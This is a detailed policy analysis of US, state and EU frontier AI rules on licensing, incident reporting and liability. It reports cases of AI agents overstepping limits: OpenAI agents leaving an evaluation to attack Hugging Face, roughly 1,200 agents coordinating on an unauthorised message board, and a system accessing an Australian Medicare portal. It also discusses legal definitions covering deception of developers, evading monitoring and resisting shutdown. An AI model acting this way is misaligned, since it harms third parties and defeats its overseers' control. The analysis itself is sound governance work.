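Licensing the training run would stop a dangerous model before anyone could steal or misuse it. But the regulator would have to judge from plans and forecasts, because there would be no model to test yet. The SAFE draft would control training indirectly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. If developers cut safety because of competitive pressure, these limits matter more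 than any test, because they directly restrict the pace of development. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on capability, since inspectors can count chips, but a developer with better algorithms could still advance quickly within it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban the development of superintelligence rather than license it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition includes systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Whoever enforced the ban would have to predict before training whether a system would reach that level.

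Internal use is easy to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a powerful system to be slowed or shut down after an incident. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. FRONTIER, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

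Release is the simplest point to require permission, because it has a date and the regulator can test a finished product. A release licence also needs a rule for updates. Without one, a developer could get approval for a weak version and strengthen it later, but an overly strict rule would delay every small fix. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives new features and the release of weights as examples of changes that may call for a new risk assessment, and leaves the exact criteria to the regulator.

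### Setting the threshold

FRONTIER adopts California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. Over the preceding three years, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only very large developers must hire an outside verifier. Because a company must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties, though an emergency order could still reach it. Anthropic's June framework, the basis of its draft bill, would cover that laboratory. It applies to developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes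 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold, and would be just as dangerous. The natural remedy is to let the regulator lower the threshold, but FRONTIER would only let it raise the threshold, even though the bill lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the things the regulator must consider. Raising the threshold makes sense if many harmless models start to exceed it, but a drafter worried about small, capable models would need to let the regulator lower it too.

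Lieu's threshold of $100 million in computing costs has a similar defect, because as computing gets cheaper, the same money trains a more powerful model. Drafters could add a capability test, so that a smaller model able to carry out a serious cyberattack on its own would also need permission. Developers would then have to test a model before they knew whether the law covered it. Drafters could limit that uncertainty by using computing power to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who needs permission.

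### What the evidence must show

An approval law has to specify how safe a model must be. FRONTIER's verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the probability and size of both. If a model promised $50 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, this standard would accept a probability of catastrophe of almost 5 per cent. A more useful model could be more dangerous and still pass. Cost-benefit analysis is meant to allow this, but the people who bear the risk may not be the people who benefit, and the developer will usually supply the estimates of both risk and benefit.

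Under the SAFE draft, by contrast, models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers could know in advance what they had to achieve, and an official could refuse a model without putting a value on its benefits. But someone must write the standards before the tests can be of much use, and rewrite them when models gain abilities that nobody had thought to test. A standard might also set a maximum probability of catastrophe, but evaluators would struggle to show that a model met it because they have no similar past catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

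### Who decides, and by when

FRONTIER would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult but may overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security. A political appointee can act quickly and answers to an elected president, but can also let political or commercial considerations override technical advice. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a federal judge in Washington. A judge is more independent but has no technical staff. The Commerce Department would also have to assemble a case before anyone could stop the model.

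The regulator also needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for frontier AI rules, warns that a requirement to pass an assessment is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. The small number of laboratories is a fairly good answer to the worry about thin expertise, since the government would need a few strong teams rather than a large inspectorate. That answer is less convincing if Congress lowers the threshold to 10^25 operations, which on CSIS's count would add about fifteen models.

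MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers, whereas SAFE would use government evaluators working inside the companies. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that legislation should require every company to admit them.

Legislators who set a deadline for licensing decisions also need to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. If the application then counts as approved, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If it counts as refused, a developer can be kept from releasing a safe model only because the agency was slow. As a compromise, the law could allow the developer to release the model after the deadline, but only to customers the regulator has already accepted.

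The date a licensing regime takes effect may matter more than any later deadline. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE draft's biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once. The July text of FRONTIER may be no faster. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If the regulator used all 180 days, the hiring requirement would also take at least 18 months to apply. FRONTIER's emergency powers, like SAFE's, would not be subject to this delay.

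### Suspension and appeal

FRONTIER sets out the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. The Secretary could act on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to notify the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too close.

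The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it by making a new finding of imminent risk each time.

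Apart from constitutional claims, a court could review the matter only after a final order. A federal district court in Washington would hear the case, and could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without ordinary court review. That would be costly for a company that recovers much of its training costs in the first few months after release. But the company's loss would be limited, while the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use during litigation may not be. Anthropic's draft instead requires a court order first.

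Two other features of the FRONTIER Act would be worth copying. First, an order could be partial. For example, it could bar general release but allow software companies to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Second, an order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, which would make it harder for the developer to get around the order by renaming the model.

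Penalties need to be large enough to deter. FRONTIER would require large developers to register, much as New York does, and would fine those that didn't $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

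### One model under three designs

A hypothetical developer is large enough that every bill covers it, and all the bills' duties are in force. On 1 March it finishes training a model that can find unknown flaws in common business software and exploit them without help. The company plans to use the model internally from 15 March, partly to help build the next one, and to sell it from 1 June. Its staff expect many attacks costing a few million dollars each. They estimate a 2 per cent chance that the first year will include an attack costing more than $1 billion.

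Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test the model before 15 March. This is the earliest check in any of the three designs. If the model failed the government's standards, the check might stop it, although Hashim and colleagues describe the Secretary's ordinary blocking power as applying to release. CAISI could also have required human oversight of the model's work on its successor.

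Under MONITOR, if approval applies only to release, the developer could begin internal use on 15 March without approval. It could not release the model on 1 June, or start selling it, until the regulator approved it, so it would have a strong reason to hand over good evidence early. But an escape from the developer's own systems in April, similar to the attack on Hugging Face, would happen before any approval was required.

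Under the July text of FRONTIER, the model would need no approval at any stage. The developer's outside verifier must report at least every six months. Suppose the verifier examines the model and decides on 10 May that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to notify the Secretary by 13 May. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 20 May, it would block the June release and last until 4 July at the latest. A final order on 1 July would keep the model off the market until 29 September.

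But the Secretary might never issue that order. The bill sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could argue about whether 2 per cent is a "material" risk. The many smaller attacks would not count, because the damage must come from a single incident. Two hundred break-ins costing $10 million each would cause $2 billion of harm without meeting the definition. Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold and would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge.

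So SAFE would require a model's first check before internal use, and MONITOR would require it before sale. Under FRONTIER, the same model might reach the market without officials making a decision. A legislature that mainly fears ordinary cybercrime would need to either require prior approval or set a lower threshold for halting a model.

### Licensing without a statute

The federal government has already begun deciding which models companies may offer, without a licensing law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June, and in August the administration drew up a framework that it has not published. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's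 approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

An informal system can start at once and change as models change, but developers cannot prepare for tests they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. Officials can reasonably keep the contents of the tests secret, because published questions would help developers train their models to pass and might help attackers too. But the government could still publish the standard a model must meet, the deadline for a decision and the reasons for a refusal without revealing how to build a weapon.

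FRONTIER would require the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions. But the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department had already published methods for preparing one. This gives the department an incentive not to publish methods, since publishing them would add to its work. A drafter who wanted open criteria should make publishing the methods compulsory.

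The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get a hearing and an appeal, whereas the informal practice has no statutory procedure. The bill might not end that practice, since officials could still restrict a model on a lesser ground, such as routine cyber risk. Anthropic's draft is broader because it would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Anthropic's experience in June and the Pentagon's ban on the company earlier in the year may help explain that clause.

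### Federal override of state law

Congress also has to decide whether a federal licence replaces the states' rules or adds to them. Companies would find one national rule easier to follow than fifty, and if state rules remained, a state could ban a model that the federal regulator had approved. The argument against replacing state rules is that California's law is already in force, while every federal duty is still a proposal.

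In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from which FRONTIER later emerged. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its override was so sweeping.

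The override in FRONTIER's July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of risks, outside verification and incident reporting. Outside verification includes requirements to obtain approval before developing or releasing a model, so a state probably could not create its own licence. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

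The bill's override of state law has no delayed starting date, but large developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks the bill requires. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own requirement, and the federal one would not yet apply. The word "new" might protect existing laws, but Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Drafters could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the matching federal duty applies.

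Lawmakers have since moved towards a federal minimum. Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law.

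The White House has opposed state rules even where no federal rule exists to replace them. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that his state's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

### New entrants, incumbents and moves abroad

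Licensing can protect established companies from competition. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, and FRONTIER's heaviest duties would fall only on developers that have already spent $10 billion. Jayapal's charter protects small companies less, because even they would need one and the framework does not define "AI company". But a small laboratory can still build a dangerous model, which is a reason to let emergency orders reach companies below the revenue thresholds, as FRONTIER would.

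Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Companies might, however, seek regulation that costs their rivals more. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 is consistent with that motive, but Anthropic's draft suggests a different kind of influence, in which a developer asks for a rule that limits the government's power over it. CNA reports that Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than FRONTIER. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the regulator published its reasons for each decision. Leaving states free to adopt stronger laws would also help, because a company that captured the federal regulator would still have to comply with California's laws.

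A developer might respond to a strict licence by moving abroad. This would achieve little if the law applied to any model sold in the country, as it can to foreign rivals' models. FRONTIER applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer would have to give up its American customers as well as its American offices to escape it. A licence for training runs or internal use is easier to escape than one for release, because a company could train and use its new models overseas and sell only older, approved ones in the United States. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale in any country at the time.

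## Designing incident reporting

A release licence does not apply when a model does damage before its release. A reporting duty can, because an incident triggers it whether or not the model is on sale. How many incidents get reported depends on which ones the duty covers, how long developers have to report and when that period starts, who reads the reports, and what happens to the companies or employees that send them.

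### Which events count

The narrowest reporting duty covers only events that cause harm. A wider one adds near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, and the widest also covers the behaviour and capabilities a model shows in tests. Harm is easy to recognise, but by the time it is reported, the regulator can no longer prevent it. Near misses are more common and give earlier warning, though someone has to judge how bad each one might have been.

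*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury that results from someone getting into, altering or stealing a model's weights. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is death or injury that results from a developer losing control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Only the fourth requires no harm, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". New York and Illinois copied all four almost word for word.

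This definition leaves large gaps. A foreign intelligence service could copy all of a frontier model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. An agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million of company records would also fall outside the definition if it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a much lower threshold for harm, at ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It would also cover a model that interferes with a shutdown order, hides something from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no damage follows. None of these events would count during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

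Representative Moran, a sponsor of that bill, has also introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, the broadest of the American texts. It would cover attempts to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons development. It would also cover a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. This wording limits the number of reports, because an event that the safeguards stopped is not a near miss, but the government would learn less about how often those safeguards are needed.

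Article 55 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these by their outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Act incident notification* points out that this definition fits the duty badly, because it covers only what has already happened, whereas the Act's preamble refers to the models' reasonably foreseeable effects. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the matter, because it applies only to the separate duty for high-risk systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*).

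### How long the developer has

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the code's deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on severity. Most of the American texts set one standard deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

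| Rule | Status in December 2026 | First report due | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
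| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | EU AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days | Becomes aware of the incident | Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | Knows or reasonably believes that it has occurred | Commerce Department |

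California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours to whichever authority can respond, such as the police.

The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose an engineer's logs support a reasonable belief on 3 March that an incident occurred, and an internal investigation confirms it on 24 March. Illinois would require a report by 6 March. In California the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident on 24 March and had until 8 April. Of the 33 days between those deadlines, 21 come from the later start and 12 from the longer period. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prevents this argument by starting the period at a reasonable belief, even if the company has not finished investigating.

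All of these deadlines still start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. A legislator could start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have known, or could require monitoring. The EU code takes the second approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must watch media reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Monitoring also matters because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company may overwrite the records that would explain an incident before it becomes aware of it.

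A short deadline produces incomplete first reports, so developers should also have to file updates. Signatories to the EU code must update the AI Office every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require supplementary reports. Under the three state laws, a developer "may" amend its first report but does not have to.

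### Who receives the report and what the public learns

An emergency office like California's can coordinate a response but has little reason to employ people who understand how models fail. New York chose its financial regulator, which already receives cyber incident reports from banks and insurers within 72 hours. That experience may make it better at noticing vague or late reports, though it will also have to hire AI specialists.

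One event could require separate filings in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The three states partly address this by letting a developer comply through a federal rule that is at least as strict, once the state has designated one. New York would still require a copy of each report. The Illinois General Assembly added that the federal rule must also require independent audits, so a federal law that covered only incidents would not qualify there.

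The public will see very little of what is reported. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and both federal bills would do the same. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. As of December 2026, no count of reports under California's SB 53 or the EU rules was known to be public.

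### The breach of Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

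The table below uses 20 July as the date of discovery. The entries for the two bills assume that Congress had already passed them and that they covered the models involved.

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Deadline | Wording on which the answer depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Arguable | 4 August | "deceptive techniques" |
| New York and Illinois | No, because neither was in force | 23 July, if they had been | The starting date, then "deceptive techniques" |
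| EU AI Act and code | Arguable | 25 July, as a serious cybersecurity breach | "serious" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | 4 August | "other structured testing" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Very probably | 27 July | "solely" |

Under California's law, the incident could count only as the fourth kind, deception, because nobody was known to have been injured and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The exclusion for tests probably would not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. But a model can break out of an isolated environment without deceiving anyone. The better evidence of deception comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200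 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Even if that counts as deceiving OpenAI, a lawyer could still dispute whether it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a much broader exclusion, which Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reads as covering this breach. Arguably it does not, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, and Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must be controlled. A clearer exclusion would end as soon as a model affected any system outside the test.

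The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, because their text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. But on 23 July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cited the breach as a reason to pass the bill, and the exclusion apparently stayed the same.

Moran's other bill handles tests better. It would exclude behaviour only if the behaviour resulted solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in production. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, but not the hacking of another company.

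OpenAI's public statement came sooner than any of these deadlines, but it was made to the press, not filed with a regulator. California's reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI also filed one there.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The second case shows how long disclosure can take when the victim does not report the incident first. In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September.

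SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of the intrusion. The law covers "unauthorized access" only to a frontier model's weights, and here the model was the intruder. The intrusion was a critical safety incident only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved deceiving OpenAI. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, even after January, because their definition is identical.

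The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably have applied, because it covers a model's attempts to obtain unauthorised access to systems. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a report would have been due by 7 September. The AI Kill Switch Act would have applied if the system was pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended. But if the access happened during training, lawyers could argue about whether training counts as structured testing. Under that bill's 15-day limit, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. If an intrusion outside the Union counts under the EU code, its five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have expired by 5 September.

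A report that met any of these deadlines might still not have reached Australia. It would have gone to authorities in the United States or Brussels, which could have passed it on but would not have had to. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, and an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. None of the American texts requires the developer to tell the victim. That duty would be easy to add, and the victim is often the one who can limit the damage, by changing passwords or closing the flaw.

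### Confidential near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

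A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings on the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The identity of someone who reports a near miss stays confidential, but after a crash the board names the airline and publishes the details.

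AI developers could copy aviation's arrangement for accidents fairly directly. Anonymous near-miss reporting would work less well, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about five frontier laboratories. Anyone who read an anonymised report about 1,200 agents and a secret message board would know which company it described. A NASA-style system could still protect the engineer who reported the problem, but it would protect the employer less, and a company that expects to be recognised may prefer not to report.

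### Public crash reports and the Cruise omission

Robotaxi companies report crashes under a more public system. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, and it publishes the data under each company's name. Journalists, researchers and rivals can compare the operators, though they need to know how far each one drives. The drawback is that each report can damage the company that files it.

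On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which revealed a fault in the car's software. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

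The case shows how the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires could leave out important facts. A developer could write that an agent accessed an outside server and that staff shut the agent down, but omit that it had first disabled an alarm. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer could argue that a small incident did not involve catastrophic risk. Legislators could prevent such omissions by requiring developers to preserve the logs, hand them over on request and correct a report when they learn it is incomplete.

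### Who investigates

California's emergency office must "review" incident reports, but SB 53's reporting provisions give it no power to question employees or inspect systems. New York's new office has broad authority to make rules and may require more information after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department subpoena witnesses and documents and investigate at home and abroad. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. The department would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

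In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the same day as the company. Such outside investigators may be more expert than any government office. But without a law they depend on the developer for access, which a company with more to hide could refuse. An AI accident board modelled on the aviation one would have a right to the evidence. It would also need some independence from the agency that approves models, because it might find that the agency should not have approved a model.

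### Under-reporting and legal exposure

A developer decides for itself whether an event meets the definition, and often nobody else knows that anything happened. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and a concealed incident has a 30 per cent chance of coming out. If it comes out, the company loses the same $50 million and pays a penalty. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, so concealment costs 30 per cent of $51 million, or about $15 million on average, and a company that considers only money will conceal the incident. With a penalty this small, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure exceeded 98 per cent.

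A larger penalty is one of three ways to change that calculation. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, so 90 days of concealment could add $180 million. The average cost of staying quiet would then be $69 million, more than the $50 million cost of reporting.

Another is to make exposure more likely by protecting employees who speak up. Illinois's act creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster. But it defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not qualify. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

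The remaining way to encourage reporting is to make it cheaper. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to $10 million, the company would do better to report even with New York's small penalty. The state laws offer little of this protection. They exempt reports from public-records requests, but that alone doesn't stop a victim's lawyer from demanding a copy from the developer. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice.

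The AI Incident Reporting Act would go much further by barring the use of a report, and any material created only to prepare it, in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings against the developer. Victims could still sue using evidence obtained independently. This is a sensible compromise for lawsuits, since victims would be no worse off than if the developer had kept silent. But the bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act to prevent a risk to public safety, but it is unclear whether this exception would let them impose a new rule on that developer. FAA practice suggests a narrower protection, which would waive penalties for near misses reported promptly and apply ordinary law to serious harm.

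### Too many reports

A broad definition of an incident can make important reports hard to find. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers behaviour showing that a model is trying to "circumvent safeguards", and that clause has no severity threshold. If a developer ran a million agents and one in ten thousand tried to get around a restriction each day, it would have 100 reportable events a day. The bill would also require reports of dangerous cyber capabilities, which every new frontier model may soon have. PYMNTS reports that Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, but officials could miss a warning among thousands of routine filings.

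Sorting reports into tiers by severity would help. A developer could report actual harm and escapes from its own systems within 72 hours, and send a monthly table of lesser events, grouped by cause. NHTSA has similarly required fast reports for serious crashes and monthly reports for many minor ones. The EU code also varies its deadlines by severity. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a comparable scale for high-risk systems, with a general limit of 15 days, ten days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements.

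A standard form also makes reports easier to sort and compare. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* records that the Commission issued one for general-purpose models in November 2025. Reports under the code should cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, whereas California's form need only include a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

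### What an insurer could learn

An insurer would learn very little about catastrophes from reports limited to harm. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of two years passing without one. Near misses are more informative because there are more of them. They also show which safeguards failed, and whether several developers had the same flaw, which could cause correlated losses.

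Reports could also show how well a developer monitors its own systems. OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and between one and three months to learn of the Medicare access. An insurer could compare delays like these across companies. A count of incidents is less reliable, because a more careful developer will find more of them.

The anonymised summaries that the states plan to publish would remove most of the information an insurer could use to tell developers apart. Suppose California's first summary lists 12 incidents and the five developers are equally large. An insurer would see an average of 2.4 incidents each. If nine came from one company, that company would have had 12 times as many as the average for the other four, but the insurer could not identify it. The insurer would learn a little about the industry's total risk but not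 which developer to charge more, so the summaries would help it spread the risk but not price it.

An insurer could ask a developer for copies of its incident reports before agreeing to cover it. The state laws restrict what agencies disclose, but they do not appear to stop developers from sharing their own filings. The insurer would still lack other developers' reports, which it would need for comparison. If a developer hid an incident when it bought cover, the AI Incident Reporting Act might also prevent the insurer from using the developer's report to the government as evidence in a lawsuit over the policy.

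New York may be the best place to start giving insurers incident data, because its Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports and already supervises insurers. The RAISE Act lets the department's new office pass reports to other government bodies but does not provide for giving them to insurers. An amendment could let the department give insurers figures for each developer, under a duty of confidentiality and without technical details that an attacker or competitor could use.

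## Deciding who is liable for AI harm

A liability insurer pays the damages its client owes and usually the cost of defending the client in court. It pays nothing for harm that the law doesn't require the client to compensate, so its premiums would leave out some dangers even if the insurer could read every developer's incident reports. Legislators therefore have to decide who is liable before they can know which risks a premium will reflect.

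Suppose the invented developer's agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking into a hospital's network and causing $65 million of damage. The developer's policy has a $5 million deductible. If the hospital must prove negligence and can do so 40 per cent of the time, the insurer's expected payout is $2.4 million a year. Under strict liability, the hospital might win 90 per cent of the time, raising the expected payout to $5.4 million. If a statute bars the lawsuit, the expected payout is zero. The model is equally dangerous under all three rules, with expected damage to the hospital of $6.5 million a year.

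### What negligence and strict liability make a developer weigh

A victim who sues a developer for negligence generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

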